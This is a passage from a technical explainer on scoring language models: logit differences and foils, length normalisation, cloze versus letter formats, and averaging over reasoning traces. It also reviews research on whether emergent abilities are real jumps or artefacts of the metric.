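The foil can be one close rival, all the other listed choices or every other token in the vocabulary. With several foils, the logit difference becomes the right answer's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over the foils. It is still the logarithm of the odds. In the toy Eiffel Tower example, where "Paris" has a logit of 4.0, it changes as follows:

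| Foils | Odds for "Paris" | Logit difference | Share of "Paris" among the tokens compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 7.39 | 2.00 | 0.881 |
| "London" | 4.48 | 1.50 | 0.818 |
| "London" and "Rome" | 2.79 | 1.03 | 0.736 |
| All four other tokens | 2.28 | 0.82 | 0.695 |

Comparing the answer with a single close rival controls for whatever the two have in common, such as being city names. With "banana" as the foil, the difference would be large for any model that predicts a city name, even one whose top prediction is "Rome". Repeating the measurement with a city name as a second foil would reveal this problem.

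Even a good foil doesn't control for a model's constant preference for one token over another. Suppose a model always gives "Paris" a logit 2 higher than "Rome", whatever the landmark. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the logit difference is 2, which looks like knowledge of the answer. On the Colosseum prompt, where "Rome" is right and "Paris" is the foil, the difference is −2, so the average over the two prompts is 0. Pairs of prompts that swap the answer and the foil therefore help distinguish knowledge of the landmarks from a constant preference.

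As a related check, Holtzman and colleagues scored the choices after the neutral prompt alone. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters scored 61.1% with the passage and question and 62.2% without them. The 61.1% is above the 50% expected from guessing but below what a program would score by always giving the more common answer.

Comparing the answer with all the listed choices controls for the format of the answer, since a model that gives "the" the highest probability can still be scored as correct. This comparison suits a study of a model's knowledge. However, the choices' combined probability may be close to zero, in which case the ranking depends on very unlikely strings.

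The total probability of the choices is therefore useful, but it doesn't measure what a model knows. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the choices from MMLU without the question, the total rose from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, near the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 percentage points but accuracy by 12. Two older models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, even tended to be less accurate with prompts that led them to put more probability on the choices.

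A comparison with the whole vocabulary controls for nothing, which makes it the right one for predicting the next token.

You can't always tell from a metric's name which alternatives the answer is compared with. lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, the documentation for a program many researchers use to test language models, defines "acc" on multiple-choice tasks as the share of questions on which the right choice has the highest log-probability of those listed. On tasks with a single string to score, "acc" is the share of strings that the model would produce by picking its top token at every step, which compares each token with the whole vocabulary. The program's Brier score uses only the listed choices, so a model can get a nearly perfect score even if it gives those choices a total probability of 0.001.

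### Answers of several tokens

The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. Suppose a model gives "Paris" −2.0 in one token and "New York City" −3.0 in three, made up of −1.5 for "New", −0.1 for "York" and −1.4 for "City". Five common scores pick different winners:

| Score | "Paris" | "New York City" | Winner |
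|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | −2.0 | −1.5 | "New York City" |
| Sum | −2.0 | −3.0 | "Paris" |
| Mean per token | −2.0 | −1.0 | "New York City" |
| Mean per character, with the leading space | −0.33 | −0.21 | "New York City" |
| Bits per byte, lower is better | 0.48 | 0.31 | "New York City" |

The sum shows which exact string the model is more likely to write. The probabilities are 0.135 for "Paris" and 0.050 for "New York City", so the model would write "Paris" 2.7 times as often. But an extra token cannot raise the sum, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones even when they are right.

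Dividing by length can overcorrect. "York" is almost certain after "New", so its log-probability is close to zero, yet it counts as a full token in the division. Long answers with predictable parts therefore get high means. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that normalising by length often creates a bias towards longer answers. The paper's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, explicitly assumes a probability for each answer length. It had less length bias than either accuracy or normalised accuracy across the benchmarks tested.

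The first token's probability is misleading when other strings start with the same token. "New" has a probability of 0.22, but some of that comes from "New Orleans" and "New Delhi".

Surface forms matter here too. "New York" without "City" has a log-probability of −1.6, or a probability of 0.20, which is higher than that of "Paris". A researcher who accepts the shorter name would conclude that the model prefers New York. (The 0.20 already includes the cases in which "City" follows, so adding the 0.050 would count them twice.)

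#### Which length to divide by

The lm-evaluation-harness offers three corrected accuracies for multiple-choice tasks. "acc_norm" divides an answer's log-probability by its number of characters, "acc_bytes" divides it by the number of bytes, and "acc_mutual_info" subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, as PMI does. EleutherAI, which develops the program, described "acc_norm" as dividing by bytes in an older post, *multiple choice normalization*. The difference hardly matters in English, where a letter is one byte, but the Japanese "東京" (Tokyo) has two characters and six bytes. Comparing old and new scores therefore requires knowing which rule the code applied.

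EleutherAI rejects dividing by the number of tokens because two models that give every string the same probability can get different scores if they split the strings differently. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) reply in *OLMES*, a standard for running multiple-choice tests, that the division only ranks the choices within one model, whose tokenizer is fixed. EleutherAI has the better argument when the aim is to compare models. If another model had "New York City" as a single token at −3.0, "Paris" would have the higher mean per token in that model, even though each name is equally likely under both models.

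Dividing by the number of characters also biases the comparison. Gu and colleagues point out that it favours "yes" over "no" because "yes" has one more letter. On BoolQ, this raised the accuracy of a small model, Pythia-1B, from 56.6% to 61.1%.

OLMES therefore sets a rule for each test. It uses PMI for three tests, including CommonsenseQA, whose choices are often unusual phrases. It corrects for answer length in characters on five others, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, and applies no correction on BoolQ. Gu and colleagues based these rules partly on principle and partly on which correction gave 15 models the highest scores. The second criterion is risky because a correction can raise scores by accident, as it did on BoolQ, where they did not follow this criterion.

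Researchers can use bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers, because it doesn't depend on how a model splits the text. It is the negative log-probability of the right answer, divided by ln 2 and by the number of bytes in the answer. It needs no foil, but because it ignores the wrong choices, it can improve while accuracy stays the same.

### Full text or letters

A model can also answer a multiple-choice question in two formats. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question and the researcher scores the full text of each choice. In the letter format, the prompt lists the choices and the researcher scores "A", "B" and so on, which removes the problem of length. Gu and colleagues report scores in both formats for two models with about 7 billion parameters each. These are their accuracies on the 1,221 questions of CommonsenseQA:

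| Format and score | OLMo-7B-0424 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze, sum | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| Cloze, mean per token | 59.0% | 68.4% |
| Cloze, mean per character | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Cloze, PMI | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Letter | 85.8% | 59.2% |

OLMo leads by 1 point with the sum and trails by 9 with characters. The 1-point lead could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, but the 10-point change in the gap is too large for that. In the letter format OLMo leads by 27 points and also beats Llama3-70B, a model ten times its size, which scores 83.2%. Perhaps OLMo saw similar questions in training. These numbers don't support a general claim about which model has more common sense.

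MMLU shows a clearer reversal because it has many questions. StableLM2-1.6B beats the older OLMo-7B by 40.4% to 28.3% in the letter format but loses by 37.1% to 40.5% in the cloze format. OLMo-7B's letter score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably hadn't learned to answer with letters. OLMo-7B-0424 learned to do this after about 400 billion tokens of training. Until then, its letter score was at chance, although its cloze score already showed some knowledge.

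For strong models, the cloze format understates ability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Llama3-70B scores 69.0% with the cloze format and 93.7% with letters. Published scores for the same benchmark can use different formats. Gu and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's ARC-Challenge score was 60.2% on one public leaderboard, which used the cloze format, and 78.6% in its developer's report, which used letters. Both scores were obtained with 25 worked examples in the prompt.

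OLMES runs both formats and keeps the higher score. This prevents a model from failing because of an unfamiliar format, but two models' scores in the same column may then come from different formats. Reporting both scores for each model would avoid that.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer token then depends on that reasoning, which changes from run to run because the model samples it at random. A researcher who scores the answer token directly after the prompt is measuring how likely the model is to give that answer without reasoning.

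Suppose a researcher samples ten traces for one prompt, and the right answer has a probability of 0.99 after six of them and 0.01 after the other four. The mean probability is

(6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.598

The mean log-probability is (6 ln 0.99 + 4 ln 0.01) / 10 = −1.85, and e^−1.85 = 0.16. Only the mean probability, 0.598, estimates how often the model gives the right answer. If these traces are typical, about 600 of 1,000 runs will have a good trace, and 594 of those will end in the right answer. So will 4 of the 400 runs with a bad trace, for a total of 598.

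The general formula adds up the same products over all possible traces:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, trace)

Sampling already weights the traces by the first factor, because the model produces probable traces more often. A plain average of the second factor over the sampled traces therefore estimates the whole sum. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning model's success rate this way.

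The 0.16 is a geometric mean, so a few very low values can lower it a lot. If the answer had a probability of 0.0001 after the bad traces instead of 0.01, the model would still be right in 594 of 1,000 runs, but the 0.16 would fall to 0.025. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the mean of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the mean. The two are equal if every trace gives the answer the same probability.

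A researcher who wants a log-probability should therefore average the probabilities over traces first and then take the logarithm, which gives ln 0.598 = −0.51 here. This does not settle whether to average probabilities or log-probabilities across different prompts. Even with the correct order, the estimated log-probability is too low on average when there are few traces. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used 32 traces per prompt for their more precise estimate and a single trace for quick checks during training.

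Ten traces also give an imprecise estimate of the probability. If 60% of traces are good and 40% are bad, the standard error of a ten-trace mean is 0.15, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 100 traces. Reading the answer token's exact probability instead of just checking which answer the model gives barely helps in this example, because nearly all of the variation comes from differences between traces.

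A single trace can be unrepresentative. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) cut traces at intermediate steps and had the model continue from each one. Sometimes the original trace ended in a wrong answer, but the most common answer among the continuations was right. Using the most probable trace instead of an average over traces isn't safe either. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) notes that an answer can be probable because many traces lead to it, even if no single trace is dominant. For example, one trace with a probability of 0.2 might lead to "Rome", while eight traces with a probability of 0.1 each lead to "Paris". "Paris" then has a probability of about 0.8, but the most probable trace ends in "Rome".

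*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) estimates the probability of each final answer after every step of a trace, which shows where the model's answer changes. A program converts each written answer to a standard label, so that different spellings can count as one answer. The answer's format seems to matter less after reasoning. In *Mind the Gap*, the choice between "D" and " D" changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU by 2.5 points without reasoning and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points after it.

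The choice of metric can still change which training method looks best for a reasoning model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding either the probability of the right answer or its log-probability. The success rates were similar, but the models trained on probability had much higher (worse) perplexity, higher even than models trained to answer without reasoning. A likely reason is that plain probability gives almost no weight to unlikely answers, as in the training experiments of Li and colleagues.

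## Testing whether an ability appears suddenly

As language models get larger, their average loss on ordinary text falls smoothly, but their scores on particular tasks can stay flat across a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

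Several of Wei and colleagues' examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. They sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and listed 67 as emergent. On the arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The claim matters for safety because it implies that dangerous abilities can also appear without warning.

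They already suspected the metric might be responsible. Many of these tasks use exact match, which gives a point only if the whole output is identical to the target, so it could hide partial progress. They ran two checks.

The first check used the loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) on six tasks that looked emergent for LaMDA. On all six, the loss fell as small models got larger, even while their accuracy stayed flat. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

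On the three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options both rose with model size at first, and separated only at the size where accuracy rose. This is possible because larger models made less extreme predictions. If a model gives a probability of 0.99 to one of two options, chosen at random, the right option's mean log-probability is (ln 0.99 + ln 0.01) / 2 = −2.31. If a model gives both options 0.5, the mean is −0.69, although this model is no better at identifying the right answer.

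In the second check, Wei and colleagues rescored three written-answer tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, metrics that give partial credit to answers that resemble the target. Scores on all three still jumped. They concluded that exact-match scoring was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps, especially since scores on many multiple-choice tasks also jumped.

### How smooth progress can look sudden

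Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the metric explains much more than that. Their argument has four steps:

1. The loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.
2. The probability of getting one token right is p = e^−loss, so it rises smoothly towards 1.
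3. An answer of L tokens is right only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, accuracy is about p^L.
4. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to p.

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| p | Accuracy, p^5 | Expected wrong tokens | Log-probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | −3.47 |
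| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 | −2.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 | −1.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 | −1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | −0.53 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.1 and the average number of wrong tokens falls by 0.5. Accuracy rises by 0.05 in the first step and by 0.26 in the last. Longer answers make the curve steeper. With 20 tokens, accuracy is about one in a million at p = 0.5 and only 0.12 at p = 0.9.

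The independence assumption is false, since a forgotten carry, for instance, can spoil several digits at once. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, but they use the formula because its curves resemble the published ones.

The formula also doesn't explain a steep rise in accuracy when answers are one token long, since p^1 is p. For multiple-choice questions, the steepness has to come from the threshold at which the right option becomes more probable than any other, as in the earlier two-token example. Average accuracy over many prompts jumps only if many of them cross that threshold at about the same model size.

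#### Test-set resolution

A small test set can make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it is. On 100 prompts, the lowest measurable accuracy above zero is 1%. A model that gets each of five tokens right with probability 0.2 has a true accuracy of 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100, so it will score zero on 100 prompts 97% of the time. A researcher would need about 9,400 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer.

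If the logits are available, a researcher can use less computation by multiplying the probabilities of the target's tokens, including the token that ends the answer. The average of this product over prompts is the expected accuracy when sampling at temperature 1, however low that accuracy is. This method doesn't need the independence assumption, because each probability is conditioned on the earlier tokens.

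Testing only a few model sizes causes a similar problem. OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3 when Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A curve that rises gradually between two sizes that far apart looks like a jump.

### Rescoring the same outputs

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had the four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the target had four or five digits, accuracy stayed low and then rose steeply as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. By this metric, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

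This supports the paper's account of the arithmetic results, since both scores were computed from the same outputs. The experiment shows that small models were making progress that accuracy didn't measure. It is weaker evidence about how steady that progress was, because with only four models, many different curves would look smooth.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also counts which metrics produced the jumps in BIG-Bench. It uses an automatic score, the total rise divided by the typical step from one model size to the next. By this score, at most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, only 4 of the 39 metrics showed any, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

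The finding that 92% of emergent cases appear under two metrics is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics. If most tasks use one of them, most emergent cases would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues give better evidence that the metric matters: many tasks have several metrics, and the others showed no jumps. They also warn that some jumps may appear by chance, because there are at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although those figures multiply to 88,000. Either number is large enough that some jumps could be noise.

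The metric can create a jump where nobody had reported one. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small image classifiers of different sizes on handwritten digits, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they gave a point only for classifying every image in a group correctly, the same classifiers seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. ROUGE, one of the partial-credit metrics Wei and colleagues used in their check, can also change somewhat steeply. In simulations, one version of it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1, so a jump under ROUGE doesn't rule out the metric as the cause.

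#### The Brier score and guessing

In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy jumped, rescored them with the Brier score and found that the jumps disappeared.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. Suppose a test has four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on "A" gets an average score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 0.25 gets a better score, 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress.

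Du and colleagues calculated that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four rescored tasks. This result depends on their assumption that the published scores were divided by the number of options, which they made because one score seemed too low for the usual formula. If they are right, much of the smooth improvement came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers, and the Brier results don't show that the jumps were caused by the choice of metric.

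Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the choice of metric probably produced the cases of emergent abilities published up to then. They don't claim that language models can't have such abilities. The evidence that the metric is responsible is good for arithmetic with several-digit answers and weaker for multiple choice.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei defends exact match as the metric people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to report exact match, but it doesn't establish whether anything changed suddenly inside the model, because a model that improves steadily may still become useful to a user suddenly.

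Token edit distance is an odd way to give partial credit for arithmetic, because it counts wrong tokens and ignores the size of the error. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 5000, then the answer 4999 is off by one but has four wrong digits, while 9000 is off by 4,000 but has only one wrong digit. A model could therefore get much better at estimating sums, which is part of learning to add, without its edit distance changing much.

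Nor does a smooth curve show that anyone could have predicted the jump. Any score that keeps rising with model size can be made into a straight line by rescaling it. In the table for five-token answers, taking the fifth root of accuracy gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. But suppose researchers have measured only the two smallest models, with accuracies of 0.03 and 0.08, and don't know which root to take. Extending a straight line to the fifth model gives these forecasts:

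| Rescaling | Forecast accuracy of the fifth model |
|---|---|
| Cube root | 44% |
| Fifth root | 59% |
| Tenth root | 79% |

All three rules fit the first two models perfectly. A smooth metric helps with prediction only if researchers choose it before seeing the larger models and know how to convert it back into accuracy. This is the problem of forecasting benchmark scores, and Wei said in his post that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do it.

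Edit distance and log-probability use information that accuracy discards, so they can distinguish two models that both score zero on accuracy, which rescaling accuracy cannot do. If one of these metrics improves while accuracy stays flat, the small models really are changing, provided that guessing could not produce the same kind of improvement.

Wei also replotted the arithmetic results with model size on a linear scale, to answer critics who attributed the jumps to the logarithmic scale. He still saw the steep rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Other critics had said that the curve would be smooth if developers trained enough intermediate sizes. Wei accepts that it might be, but replies that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat part.

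Wei points out that performance on some tasks also improves unevenly under continuous metrics. When LaMDA models converted text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss curve had a large kink where the score began to rise sharply. This evidence is limited to one task and one model family, but the loss is based on log-probability, which reflects even small gains.

### Multiple-choice tests that still show a threshold

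Du and colleagues used continuous metrics to look for jumps in performance. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then plotted each model's scores on 12 tests against its training loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

Scores on eight tests improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, which consists of math word problems. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.11 for the next token.

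Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and the probability of the right choice, and found the same loss threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it didn't fall below the 0.75 expected from guessing until the loss reached the threshold.

It matters whether these probabilities are shares of the four options or of the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model always splits its probability equally among "A" to "D", and their total probability rises from 0.4 to 1.0. The right letter's share of the vocabulary then rises from 0.10 to 0.25, although the model is still guessing. The guessing level of 0.75 implies that the Brier scores used shares of the options. Du and colleagues don't say which they used for the probability of the right choice. Their plots mark a guessing level for each metric, which suggests shares of the options there too, but the Brier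 result is safer to rely on.

The result shows a threshold more clearly than a jump. Scores stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2, then climbed gradually. Such a climb is hard to predict from the flat part, so it fits the definition of an emergent ability, but that doesn't mean the ability appeared abruptly.

The models may simply have learned how to answer with letters at the threshold on MMLU, as the OLMo model that Gu and colleagues followed through training did. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, improved from the start, which is evidence against this explanation. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the questions. Scoring MMLU in the cloze format at the same checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) would help decide between the two explanations.

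The GSM8K results call for more caution because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match on the final answer. The model writes out a chain of reasoning first, and one bad step can make that answer wrong. An all-or-nothing metric could produce that threshold by itself.

#### Opposite trends within one test

An average score can stay flat while the scores behind it change. Wu and Lo (2025) tested 56 models and sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They used a variant of the Brier score, −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the listed options.

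Scores on the hardest questions first fell as training compute grew, then rose. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so the average score stayed flat. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started their second rise.

One of the hard questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Smaller models gave this answer an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse on such a question than one that guesses.

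Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold, and the early part of each curve shows those same models. If these models share a habit such as preferring "A", questions with the answer "A" will look easy, and the easy and hard groups will separate as the habit grows stronger. Defining difficulty with one set of models and plotting another would avoid this. The sorting is less likely to explain the later rise on both easy and hard questions, because models above the threshold weren't used to define difficulty.

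Their overall results also show that the effect of the metric depends on the task. Under their continuous score, performance on a set of questions in Persian improved smoothly, but performance on MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic still rose sharply beyond a threshold they had marked by eye on the accuracy curve.

### Random seeds and success or failure

Most scaling curves show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's initial values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds per size, and at many sizes the models formed two clusters, one with accuracy near zero and another with high accuracy.

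Accuracy alone could exaggerate such a split. If all 40 digits must be right, a probability of 0.90 per digit gives an accuracy of 1.5%, and 0.99 gives 67%. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the loss on the worst digit of each sum and averaged it over the test set. This metric is continuous, meaning that a small change in the logits always changes it by a small amount. The two clusters still appeared with this metric.

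This is good evidence against a pure threshold effect, but log-probability could still exaggerate the gap because it saturates. Runs that solve the task easily all have a loss near 0, even if their logits differ a lot, so a broad spread of runs could look more like two groups. Plotting the logit difference between the correct digit and the wrong token with the highest logit would test this.

For their second result, Zhao and colleagues took 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, replaced part of each copy's upper layers with random values, and trained the copies further on a mixture of 10% MMLU questions and 90% news text. The copies' accuracies formed two clusters, one near 0%, because those models didn't answer with a letter, and the other at 25% or more. The log-probabilities were also clustered (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001). Saturation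 can't explain this result as easily, because even the better models were far from certain of the answers, so their losses were not close to 0. When MMLU questions made up only 5% of the mixture, the weak models' log-probabilities formed clusters that were not visible in their accuracies.

In this experiment, the models that succeeded had mainly learned to answer in the required format. The experiment also doesn't show how often separate training runs of a full-sized model would split into successes and failures, because these models started from one that was already trained.

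#### How chance can produce a jump

When training runs fall into two clusters, successes and failures, a gradual trend can look sudden. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 30% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 70% for a large one. A researcher who trains one model of each size has about a 25% chance (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7) of seeing only the large one succeed. The plot would then show a jump at the largest size, even though the chance of success rises by the same amount at each step. Another researcher with different seeds might see the jump at the medium size, or see the small model succeed and the medium one fail.

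The addition models behaved much like this. As Zhao and colleagues increased the number or width of layers, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The most common result jumped because success became more common than failure, while averages over seeds changed more smoothly.

There was also a real threshold in size, with successful runs appearing abruptly when the models reached three layers, or when each layer had two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens). The success rate rose above half only at larger sizes, so a study with one seed per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

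So individual models did jump from failure to success, but the chance of success changed gradually over most of the range. Zhao and colleagues found that a change in this chance can make bigger models look worse. On a counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as models became wider, but the accuracy of the successful runs rose throughout.

### Jumps within one training run

An ability can also appear suddenly during the training of a single model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ten random seeds for each.

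Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. The four tasks were finishing a repeated string of digits, completing a word seen earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and the John-and-Mary task. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present once the correct token ranked first in the whole vocabulary. On the digit task, some of the smallest models never reached that point, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also reached it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds.

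The probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart out of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1% of the run. (For abilities that appear very early this is less impressive, because 1,000 steps can then be half of all the training so far.)

#### Would the jump appear in log-probability?

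Baherwani and colleagues present probability as a continuous metric that still shows jumps. Probability is continuous, but it turns a steady rise in the logits into an S-curve. They report no log-probabilities for the Pythia models, so readers have to calculate how much of the jump the S-curve could explain.

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the correct one starts with a probability of 1/50,000, so the logarithm of its odds is −10.8. If the log-odds rise steadily over 50 checkpoints to 0 (a probability of 0.5), they gain about 0.22 per checkpoint. At that pace, the probability takes about ten checkpoints to go from 0.1 to 0.5. If it instead went from 0.05 to 0.80 between two neighbouring checkpoints, the log-odds would rise by 4.3, 20 times the steady pace, and the log-probability by 2.8. A jump of that size would be visible on any of the continuous metrics.

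The S-curve alone therefore can't explain a rise that takes only one interval late in training. But the rise could still be the last stage of a gradual improvement. If the right token's probability had slowly climbed from 0.00002 to 0.05 beforehand, its log-probability would have gone from −10.8 to −3.0, almost three quarters of the way to 0. On a probability plot, that climb would look almost flat. The checkpoints are public, so anyone can compute the log-probability curve.

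The same paper has evidence from an artificial task where this problem hardly arises. A one-layer transformer read 16 random bits and had to predict 16 new ones, each determined by whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of 1s. The loss on each output bit plateaued and then dropped abruptly, at different times for different bits. With only two possible answers, guessing gives a loss of 0.69 and a logit difference of 0. A plateau at that level can hide little progress, so these jumps look real in log-probability too. It is less certain how far this result applies to ordinary language tasks.

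#### Transplanting attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues also used activation patching to look for a cause of the jumps. They copied attention patterns, which describe how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, from 16 attention heads in the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the rise in the correct token's probability. On the digit task, two of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the place where the same string had occurred before.

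This supports the claim of a real change because it links the jump to a specific difference inside the model that researchers can test by intervening. It doesn't show that the change was instantaneous, since the two checkpoints may be 1,000 steps apart.

The researchers also found that transplanting more heads raised the probability more, and concluded that the ability depends on several heads together. But because probability follows an S-curve as log-odds increase, heads can seem to depend on each other even if their effects on log-odds simply add up. Suppose the right token starts at a probability of 0.02 and each of 16 heads adds 0.3 to its log-odds. One head raises the probability by less than 0.01, but all 16 raise it to 0.71. Measuring the effects in log-odds or logit difference would show whether the heads depend on each other or their effects just add up.

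Using one prompt per task makes the jumps easier to see. Baherwani and colleagues found that the jumps came at different times for different prompts on the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. For copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 most important attention heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. This suggests that the models use some of the same heads across prompts, but also many that are specific to each prompt.

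### Telling a metric effect from a real jump

A researcher who sees accuracy jump can check the result in the following order. The first four steps require no new training.

1. Score the same models on the same prompts by log-probability and logit difference. For an answer of several tokens, record each token separately.
2. Mark the level of guessing on every plot. With four options, it is a log-probability of −1.39 (as a share of the options), a Brier score of 0.75 and an average logit difference of 0 between the right option and a wrong one. Progress towards this level from below may only mean that the model has become less confident in wrong answers.
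3. Calculate the accuracy that the log-probabilities imply. For written answers, multiply the token probabilities for each prompt and average the products. If they rise as steeply as the measured accuracy while the log-probability per token rises steadily, the metric is enough to explain the jump. If only sampled outputs are available, use about 3/a prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a true accuracy of a.
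4. Plot prompts separately or in groups, and try a second answer format. An average can hide opposite trends, and it can smooth out jumps that happen at different times. If only the letter score jumps and the cloze score rises steadily, the model has probably learned the format.
5. Add checkpoints or model sizes inside the interval where the jump occurred. If the logit difference is rising steadily, each half of the interval will contain about half of the rise. If there is a real jump, most of the rise will stay in one half.
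6. Repeat the training with several seeds and plot every run. If that costs too much for large models, small ones can at least show whether the task tends to produce two clusters.

| Pattern after rescoring | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy jumps, but log-probability per token and logit difference rise steadily | A metric effect |
| Logit difference stays near 0, then climbs gradually | A real threshold without a sudden jump |
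| Logit difference jumps, and the jump stays within one part of the interval when checkpoints are added | A real jump in that training run |
| Runs form two clusters in logit difference, and the share of successes grows with size | Real jumps in single models, with a gradually changing chance of success |

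## Predicting benchmark accuracy from smaller models

Training a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so developers test their choices on small models first. They may want to forecast a score, such as a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU, or to find out which of two training datasets will produce the better large model. A score forecast is good if its error is small. For a choice between datasets, only the order matters, so researchers measure decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs in which the dataset that does better with small models also does better at full size. Random guessing would give a decision accuracy of about 50%.

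Loss on ordinary text falls smoothly enough to be fairly easy to forecast. Benchmark accuracy is much harder to forecast, even though it is calculated from the same kind of log-probabilities.

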